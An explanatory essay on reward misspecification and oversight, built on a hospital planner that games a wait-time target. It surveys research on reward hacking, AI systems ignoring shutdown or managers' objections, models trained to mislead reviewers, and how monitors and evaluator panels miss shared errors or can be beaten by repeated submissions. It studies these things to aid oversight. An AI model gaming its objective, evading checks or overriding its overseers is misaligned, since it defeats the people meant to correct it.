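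The proofs assume that the verifier stays fixed, that the verifier never rejects a right answer, and that the record contains no information about correctness beyond its labels. Allowing the verifier to reject right answers doesn't restore any guarantee, because it only adds possible truths to those the monitor already can't tell apart. Dropping either of the other assumptions could help. For example, new tests might expose some wrong answers, and so might an audit that reveals whether particular answers are right.

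The results rule out a monitor that works whatever the truth is, but a monitor could still succeed on a particular task if it had enough information about that task to exclude some of the cases. For example, someone who knows that the digit task requires the whole sequence can see that the copied hints are wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a planner with a fixed list. In the hospital planner's scores, the ambulance queue adds 10 points to the recorded four-hour share and the rota adds 6. Those scores would be the same if the managers cared only about the published figure, so the planner can't learn from them that the managers want patients treated sooner. But a planner built on a language model has probably learned a lot about what hospitals are for, and its training data may even include accounts of hospitals gaming the target. It could suspect the queue because of that knowledge, though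 not from checking the score.

### Reports from somewhere else

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* had shown a similar limit in 2017 for the agent described earlier, which observes a reward in each state it visits. A faulty sensor, a badly written objective or tampering can make the observed reward false. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

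Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent knows nothing about which rewards might be false. Then for every possible environment there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, but the errors also change so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$, so a strategy that does well in one does badly in the other. As a result, no strategy can have a worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible strategy. For example, if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for baking might be the false one.

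Limiting the errors doesn't necessarily help. The paper also considers environments where only a few states have false rewards, most states are reasonably good, and the agent can never get trapped. In the worst case, with 100 states whose rewards might be false, an agent that maximizes the observed reward and one that treats it only as evidence of the true reward both end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 per step. Once the second agent has visited every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its prior beliefs, but that state is the worst of all in some environment consistent with everything the agent has seen.

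The difficulty is that each state reports only on itself, so nothing ever contradicts a state that exaggerates its own reward. The paper's remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false reports:

| | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
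|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports only on itself | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state reports on both | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

When both states give the same full report, that report can be false only if both are corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a majority vote of more than $2q$ reports, or from one report received in a state known to be safe. If three states might be corrupt, seven reports are enough. The paper suggests that people could evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, or that the agent could learn from stories, which can describe almost any situation.

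In the hospital, an ambulance service's log of when each crew arrived could serve as a report from elsewhere, showing the wait that the emergency department's own clock leaves out. But the theorem covers only faults that depend on where the agent receives a report. If everyone measured waits from handover, the reports would all be wrong in the same way, and the agent couldn't distinguish them from reports that were all correct.

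### Why a planner that is certain won't look

Even if the ambulance log is available, the hospital's planner has to decide whether to read it. Suppose that reading it costs the equivalent of half a point, and that it would show patients waiting just as long under the queue plan. The queue would still add 10 points to the recorded share, and so would remain the best plan by T. Under the formula for the value of a check, the log is worth

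$$10 - 10 - 0.5 = -0.5$$

The planner should therefore not read the log. It should also ignore any other evidence that concerns only V, because that evidence doesn't change the estimates of T that the planner uses to choose. More computing power makes the log easier to read but never gives reading it a positive value.

Information about V could be of some use to the planner if the managers could block a plan. The planner would then have a reason to predict their objections, but it could use the prediction to find a description of the queue that they would approve.

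### Treating the written objective as evidence

Designers can give a planner a reason to look for faults in its objective by having it treat the objective as evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this. The method assumes that designers write an objective with particular situations in mind and tend to choose one that produces good behaviour in those situations. The objective therefore provides little evidence of what they want in situations they never considered.

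In one published example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt paths and grass, then sends it somewhere that also has lava. Her written objective doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shorter route.

The method represents a possible true objective as a list of weights $w$, one for each feature of a route, such as the amount of grass it crosses. It then updates its beliefs about the weights:

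$$P(w \mid \text{written objective}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the written objective, and $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the routes that this objective produces on Alice's test maps. The product $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is how good those routes are if $w$ is the true objective. The number $\beta$ is how skilled the robot assumes Alice is, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well the other objectives she could have written would have done.

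No route on the test maps crosses lava, so the lava weight has no effect on $w^\top\tilde\phi$ or on $Z(w)$. The robot's probability distribution over the lava weight therefore stays as wide as it was at the start. The robot has learned that Alice dislikes grass, and this distribution still represents its uncertainty about lava.

Being unsure what lava is worth isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth 5 points or −5. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will take the shortcut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each route by its lowest score under several plausible objectives. A square of lava then counts as −5 points, so the robot goes around it.

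In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written objective literally, even when the designer had given them no feature that identified lava. The advantage was much less clear when the robots first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because they could mistake lava for the target.

A robot this cautious avoids anything its designer never mentioned, so it will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem. Designers can also supply more evidence at the start. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that lets them write a separate objective for each of several environments, then combines these objectives into one by treating each as an observation of what they want.

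Suppose the hospital's managers tested their target only on quiet days, when staff take over each patient as soon as the ambulance arrives. Counting from arrival and counting from handover give the same result on those days, so once ambulances started to queue, a planner using inverse reward design would be unsure which of the two the managers meant.

### When it pays to ask

If the planner thinks the two meanings are equally likely, the rota is worth 6 points and the queue either 10 or nothing, as they were before the planner read the software's rules. By the same calculation, a reliable answer from the managers is worth 2 points before any deduction for asking, whereas the ambulance log was worth nothing to the planner that was certain of its objective.

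The planner has to ask about a case where the two meanings lead to different choices. A manager who puts more doctors on duty on a quiet day would do so under either meaning, so watching that decision doesn't reveal which one is right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this more generally. If every action that is optimal under the true goal is also optimal under another possible goal, seeing a person take one of those actions can't make a robot certain of the true goal, however reliably the person acts.

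In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a robot should let a person overrule it. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person stop it. If the person always makes the right choice, announcing the action is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The same reasoning applies to any free and reliable information.

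The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can turn into a cost if the person makes mistakes. In the following example, a good plan is worth 10 points, a bad one is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0:

| Planner's confidence that the plan is good | Act without asking | Ask a manager who is always right | Ask a manager who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
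| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the planner's confidence is $p$ and the manager's error rate is $e$, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and asking is worth $10(p-e)$. For a plan that is more likely good than bad, asking is therefore better only while

$$1-p > e$$

The planner should ask the manager as long as it is more likely than the manager to be wrong about the plan. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a model where the person first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the rest. When the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

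### When the rule for inferring values is wrong

A planner that treats the written target as evidence about V still needs a rule for inferring V from it. That rule is now its stated objective, so Yudkowsky's objection on Arbital, which the brain-scan example illustrated, applies too. If the rule is wrong, the planner loses its caution as it becomes certain of the wrong target.

For example, the hospital's planner might assume that managers want whatever they approve. But the managers see only a monthly report of recorded waits, and they approve every plan that improves it. After enough approvals, the planner is 99% sure that recorded waits are what they want. Then a manager visits the ambulance bay and objects to the queue. If the planner assumes managers are wrong 5% of the time, it will treat the objection as a mistake, as in the last row of the table. Ignoring the manager would be sensible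 if the planner's 99% confidence were justified, but that confidence depends on the false assumption that managers want whatever they approve, and more approvals will only increase it.

The approach relies on the planner being unsure wherever its objective and V differ. Arbital argues that a wide search will tend to find cases where the two differ but the planner is sure. If designers made the planner permanently unsure, so that no evidence could reduce its uncertainty, a person shouting "stop" wouldn't count as evidence either. If they instead made it avoid every plan that might be bad, it might never act, and they would be tempted to turn off this caution in cases that look safe. The planner could then exploit any flaw in their definition of a safe case.

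*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the programmers make a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to maximize a person's reward but has to infer that reward from the person's behaviour. In Carey's first game, the system can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, and only the person knows which. The person recommends an action, and the system decides whether to take it.

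There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the system calculates the bad outcome as 54 instead of −50. The risky action then looks better than the safe one whatever the person recommends. In 5% of games, the system is faulty and the outcome is truly bad, which lowers the person's average score by 2.5 points per game. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the person loses about 1 point per game.

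Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty system compares zero points for shutting down with at least 2 for carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the order, the person can gain 0.9 points on average by recommending the safe action and shutting the system down if it ignores the advice. But this fails if the system can avoid the situation in which the order works. Carey also tries giving the system as many points for shutting down as it would otherwise have expected to get. Whether the system then avoids that situation depends on whether doing so gains or loses it a trivial number of points.

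The theorems in favour of deferring assume that the system draws correct conclusions about the person's reward, so they don't cover these games. Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same trouble as a sign error. In the hospital, the planner might consider only two meanings of waiting, from handover to seeing a doctor and from handover to leaving the department. Neither counts the time in the ambulance. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the weight of the evidence, so a meaning that starts with zero probability stays at zero however often the managers object.

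A system can run some tests on its own model. Carey describes a proposal called policy mixing, in which the system follows the person's orders for a set number of steps and then checks whether its model predicted them accurately. In a longer version of the first game, this could catch the sign error, because the faulty model predicts that the person will recommend the risky action, and the person would keep recommending the opposite. The test works because the person's orders contain information that the system's scores don't. It would miss a fault that made no difference during the trial, such as measuring waits from the wrong starting point when no ambulances queued. Carey warns more generally that a system protected against some kinds of modelling error can still ignore people because of other kinds.

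### What defenders of uncertainty can answer

Defenders can reply that hard-coded obedience has its own dangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. A system that can judge when a person is likely to be mistaken is more useful than one that obeys every order. Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for cases where the system's judgment has failed, so it should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally one small module that the programmers have verified.

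A second defence is that an imperfect prior is still better than certainty. A planner that is certain of its objective has no reason to ask about it, whereas one that considers two possible meanings will ask which is meant when they lead to different choices, and the answers will reveal some of its mistakes. Carey's games show that uncertainty can fail to protect people, but their error rates and payoffs are invented, so the games can't show how often it would fail in practice.

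Designers can also improve the prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* asks whether designers could use what they know about people to choose priors that favour deferring to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that inverse reward design can't be expected to work well unless its prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true objective. They also note that their model of designers' mistakes is simple, and plan to extend it to cover systematic mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out a further assumption, that the designer knows the true objective at least implicitly. If the hospital's managers have never thought about ambulances, a question may prompt them to form a view, but the planner can't infer one from the target they wrote.

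Using several kinds of evidence makes an agent less dependent on any one rule. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* points out that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgments, and predicts that agents combining such sources will be the safest. It also shows that watching people may not be enough, because an agent that consistently misreads what a person does in one state can conclude that the person likes that state and stay there for good. Evidence from other sources could correct the mistake, provided those sources don't misjudge the same state in the same way.

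## What makes a second evaluator independent

A second evaluator is independent to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's on the plans the planner is likely to pick. For example, an ambulance service's log can correct an emergency department's clock, even if crews sometimes enter times late, because the two have different faults. But two evaluators can score hundreds of ordinary plans differently and still both overrate the same plan that exploits a loophole, which is the one the planner will pick.

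### Three ways for evaluators to differ

A second evaluator can be a different model, have different information or answer a different question.

If the hospital's managers ask another company's model how much each plan would add to the recorded four-hour share, that model may detect a mistake in the first model's simulation of ambulance arrivals. It will still give the ambulance queue 10 points, because 10 is the correct answer to the managers' question.

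Giving a second evaluator different information helps when that information bears on the question. Suppose both evaluators judge whether patients will get treated sooner, but the first sees only the recorded waits while the second also sees the ambulance log. The first will probably approve the queue, and the second has the evidence to reject it. If they were asked only for the recorded share, the log would make no difference and both would answer 10.

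Asking a different question can reveal a flaw in the objective, even with the same model and the same information. If the managers ask the planner's own language model whether making ambulances wait outside gets anyone treated sooner, it may well answer no. In the rubric experiment, the same three judges preferred the trained model's answers when marking with the rubric, but the original model's answers when marking without it.

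A new model can therefore reduce errors in estimating T, but to avoid a flaw in a shared objective, the evaluator needs a new question or new information that it is allowed to use. The new question will have its own flaws, such as counting a quick chat with a nurse as treatment, but it's still useful if few plans exploit the flaws in both questions.

How the planner combines the scores also matters. Say one evaluator counts waits from handover and the other from arrival. The rota gets 6 points from both, while the queue gets 10 from the first and 0 from the second. The queue's average is 5, so a planner that averages the scores will choose the rota. But if the queue got 20 points from the first evaluator, its average would be 10 and the planner would choose it. A planner that uses the lower of the two scores would give the queue 0 in both cases, but it would also reject some good plans that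 one evaluator underrates.

### How a shared error limits a panel

The benefit of averaging several evaluators depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Take a panel of $J$ evaluators whose errors $e_j$ each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, then divides by $J^2$:

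$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{(J-1)\rho}{J}\right)$$

With four evaluators and a correlation of 0.5, this is $\sigma^2(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.625\sigma^2$. Four independent evaluators would have brought it down to $0.25\sigma^2$. The effective panel size is the number of independent evaluators that would do as well:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

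A panel of four is therefore worth 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent evaluators. Doubling the panel to eight raises this only to about 1.8, and no panel with this correlation can exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2. If every evaluator knows T exactly, they all misjudge V by the same amount, T − V. The correlation is then 1, so a panel of any size is worth one evaluator.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for best-of-N selection. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve and average zero for each prompt, the panel overrates the selected candidate by at most

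$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\,\ln N}$$

on average. Since $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$ is $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, the limit for a panel choosing among $N^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates is the same as the limit for one evaluator choosing among $N$. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 can therefore choose among 256 candidates with the same limit as a single evaluator choosing among 32. If the four were independent, they could choose among about a million.

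### What disagreement leaves out

Disagreement within a panel looks like a natural warning sign. To see what it can detect, split each evaluator's error into a part $c$ that all of them share and a part $u_j$ of its own, with the parts unrelated to each other. Afrin and Shihab show that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

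where disagreement is the average squared distance of the individual scores from their mean. The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula at all. Three panels of four evaluators, each with a total error variance of 1, show the effect:

| Variance of shared error | Variance of each evaluator's own error | Average disagreement | Variance of the panel's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
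| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

The panel whose evaluators agree most has the least reliable average score. A planner that penalised disagreement would reject plans that only one of the four evaluators overrates, but it would keep a plan that all four overrate equally.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of a panel's scores alone can separate an error the evaluators share from real differences in quality, because both can produce the same scores. Moya and colleagues' monitor had the same problem with a single verifier.

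Measuring the shared error requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure rates an answer too high, every member of the panel appears to have rated it too low, so noise in the measure looks like a shared error. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this in theory. But when Afrin and Shihab compared the rankings of two held-out models from different families, the correlation was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

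The main audit used reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Two small language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a panel of four reward models from three families picked the one it rated highest. The effective panel size was 1.56 for one language model's answers and 1.49 for the other's. Compared with a single reward model, the panel cut the overrating of the chosen answer by about a third in one case, from 1.19 to 0.80 on a standardised scale, and by nearly half in the other, from 1.27 to 0.69. The quality lost by not choosing the best available answer fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

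The figure of about 1.5 could be too low or too high. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against one held-out reward model. If that model's errors were unrelated to the panel's, they made the panel look more correlated than it was. If it shared the panel's mistakes, those mistakes cancelled out of the measurement and made the panel look less correlated than it was. Afrin and Shihab also audited only one panel of four and gave no margin of error for the effective size.

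A second audit used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Five reward models together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8 points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. The language model that wrote the answers got only 3% right, so the comparison is based on a small number of correct answers.

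### Early experiments with ensembles

In 2023, two teams tested whether combining several reward models protects against the errors of any one of them. Both used language models much smaller than today's. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment, supplying the training labels and defining V. The researchers then selected from up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

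The ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over single reward models. With a random 25% of the labels flipped, the gain rose to about 75%. The flipped labels may have led the five models to make different errors, which averaging could reduce, but the single models may also have been easier to beat. With flipped labels, the quality of the answer chosen by average score still fell once the list grew long enough. Taking the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented this.

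Five models won't learn the same systematic mistake from random flips, but they might from human ratings. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) worked mainly with human preferences. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data.

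The reward models disagreed about the answers that selection favoured. When one reward model chose the best of several answers, others from the same pretraining run rated its choice higher than those from different runs did. On two of the three tasks, reward models from different runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Consistent with this, ensembles that mixed pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both worked better than one reward model.

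Some errors remained even in the mixed ensembles because every member made them. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summaries became too long when the training rewarded quality, and too short when it rewarded factual accuracy.

Which errors matter also depends on the agent doing the searching. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated agent that should stay in one of two rooms, with a reward model that learned from comparisons of the agent's own behaviour. The agent rarely entered the other room, so the reward model had little data about that room and sometimes gave it high scores by accident. The original agent behaved well anyway, but when the researchers froze the reward model and trained new agents on it, many did far worse. Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this toy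 setting because each model gave accidental high scores in different places.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

A designer might choose evaluators from different companies in the hope of making them more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

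These shared mistakes distort grading. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it grades, it marks that answer right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the marks that nine judges gave to 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Using a judge that isn't itself being graded does not remove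 this bias. The researchers also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and didn't show that similarity caused the higher marks.

The most direct measurement of a panel comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. The nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, for an effective panel size of 2.2. Several changes made little difference or made things worse:

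| Change to the panel or task | Effective panel size |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Different wording of the instructions | 2.17 |
| Judges reason step by step before answering | 1.94 |
| Only the best judge from each of the seven families | 1.93 |
| Choosing the better of two answers to a prompt | 1.99 |

Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all consisted of judges from different families. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that error rate would have been about 0.02%.

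"Wrong" here means disagreeing with most readers, and Kohli deliberately included many items that readers disagreed on. Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though, because the panel's effective size was only 2.7 even on items where at least 80% of readers agreed. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 67.5% for the average judge. The best judge was right 71.8% of the time, but nobody can identify the best judge without knowing some correct answers. On other tasks the best judge clearly beat the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on legal questions, where a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%.

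The 2025 and 2026 studies show that different brand names are weak evidence that evaluators are independent. However, the studies use fixed sets of questions, and none selects the highest-scoring answer from a long list, so the correlation on plans that win a search could be higher or lower than the one they measured.

### Separate programs from one specification

Software engineers had the same problem much earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the finished programs vote on each output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a missile-interception program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs.

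Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. But failures coincided far more often than chance would predict, with as many as eight programs failing on the same input. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 127. The post makes the same comparison for *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents from five vendors. The Pascal versions failed together on 426 inputs, compared with six expected if failures were independent.

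People who write programs separately can still find the same parts difficult or misread the same ambiguous sentence. The shared specification may cause many of the failures their programs have in common, but Shape of Code reports no known published study that tests this. Voting among programs can still improve reliability when their failures are not independent, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus cite work by Hatton that found useful gains.

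The 1986 experiment could not have detected a fault in the specification itself. Knight and Leveson counted an output as a failure if it differed from the output of a trusted reference program for the same task. If the specification had described the wrong task, all 28 programs could have agreed, and the experiment would have recorded no failures.

Knight and Leveson also describe an earlier project, by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, that did address this kind of fault. The team had two specifications prepared independently and compared them before anyone wrote the programs, which exposed faults in the specifications. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three specification languages. Knight and Leveson considered those independent only in their syntax. The hospital's managers could likewise have two people define a "wait" independently. If one starts counting at arrival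 and the other at handover, comparing their definitions reveals the ambiguity before any planner exploits it.

### When a check becomes a filter

A second evaluator with a new question and its own information can still lose its value if the planner uses it too often. Imagine one that misses 10% of loophole plans, with each miss independent of the others. If the planner submits a single loophole plan, the chance that it passes is 10%. If the planner submits 50 in turn, the chance that at least one passes is

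$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

Adding another evaluator helps, but how much depends on whether the two miss the same plans. If each misses a fraction $p$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, they both miss a fraction $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. For $p = 10\%$, that is 1% when the misses are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. The table gives the chance that at least one loophole plan passes:

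| Loophole plans submitted | One evaluator | Two evaluators, correlation 0.5 | Two independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 18% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 94% | 39% |

These figures apply if an evaluator's chance of missing one plan doesn't depend on whether it missed another. If all 50 plans are small variations on the ambulance queue, an evaluator will probably treat them alike, and the chance that at least one gets past a single evaluator stays closer to 10%. If the planner tries many different tricks, the chance is closer to the figure in the table.

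A held-out check avoids this problem because the planner uses it only once, on the plan it has already chosen. If the plan fails, the managers find out why instead of letting the planner submit the next one. If failure automatically led to another attempt, the check would become part of the selection process.

A pass is stronger evidence when the planner did not use the second evaluator to choose the plan. Suppose the managers think it equally likely that the planner's top 50 plans are all loophole plans or all sound. Sound plans always pass, and each loophole plan has an independent 10% chance of passing. If the top plan passes a held-out check, the probability that it is a loophole plan falls from 50% to 9%. If the managers learn only that the planner found some plan among the 50 that passes, the probability falls only to 49.9%, because at least one would almost certainly pass even if all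 50 were loophole plans.

Feedback can weaken the check further. A planner that sees why each plan failed can write the next one to avoid that objection, so the miss rate may rise above 10% with successive plans. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit on overrating to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new candidate stay as small and as balanced as before, given the search's history so far. They caution that this condition can fail when a model keeps training against the evaluators.

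Managers who must use a check as a filter should at least have the planner report how many plans the check rejected. If the check rarely rejects sound plans, nine rejections in a row suggest that the planner's list is full of plans that exploit loopholes, and that a tenth plan that passes is probably one of them.

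## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

A person who knows why a target was set can ask a new question about a plan and bring in facts missing from the record. Suppose the hospital's planner must send its chosen plan, the ambulance queue, to a manager for approval.

### Two ways to review the same plan

One manager asks whether the plan meets the target. He reads the simulation results, confirms that the clock starts at handover, and agrees that the queue would add 10 points to the recorded share, so he approves the plan. Another week of review would only make him more confident, because he is checking the plan against the same target it was designed to meet.

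Another manager asks whether the plan is what the hospital wanted. She pictures a patient lying in an ambulance for two hours while the crew can't answer its next call, and she rejects the plan. She can do this even though nobody had written a rule about ambulances, and she may only work out what the rule should have been afterward.

A hospital reviewer can catch a flawed target only if she understands what the plan would do. If the summary says "align handover with bay availability", she may never realize that patients would wait in ambulances until a bay is free. She also has to keep asking whether the plan is good for patients, even when the approval form covers only the target. She needs enough time to think through the consequences and the authority to refuse a plan that would improve the hospital's published figures.

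### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well reviewers judge work that training has shaped to win approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic score in place of human ratings.

The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

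| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases.

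The programming task comes closest to a misspecified objective. A correct program had to pass all the tests for its problem, about 34 on average, but the training reward required only the two simplest. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. After training, wrong programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, which made reviewers rely more on testing.

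The reviewers' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simple tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49), so the reviewers shared much of the reward's error. They spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes. When models were trained on actual correctness instead, their wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often.

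### Reviewing the work of newer agents

More recent studies cover AI agents that carry out a whole task and hand over the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input.

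The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the difference may be time spent fixing the code. A visible failure also made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

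These participants had a written brief to compare the code with. A manager reviewing the ambulance queue has to think of the missing requirement herself, which may be harder.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested reviewers who judged by their own standard. Four maintainers of open-source projects decided whether they would accept each of 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) into the project. The pull requests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and all but 31 had passed its automated tests.

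The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't cover.

The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. Reviewers who can reject work for any reason will therefore reject some good work. The models had one attempt and no feedback. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models might do better.

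### Review in everyday work

Outside experiments, reviewers often ask the first manager's question. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, reports that when code is hard to review, some developers treat test results as a guarantee that it is correct.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had made to fix performance problems and that projects had accepted. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Of the 28 changes whose tests the researchers could check against the old code, 17 had tests that the old code also passed, so passing them was no evidence of a fix. The study included only accepted changes, so it can't show how many bad ones reviewers stopped.

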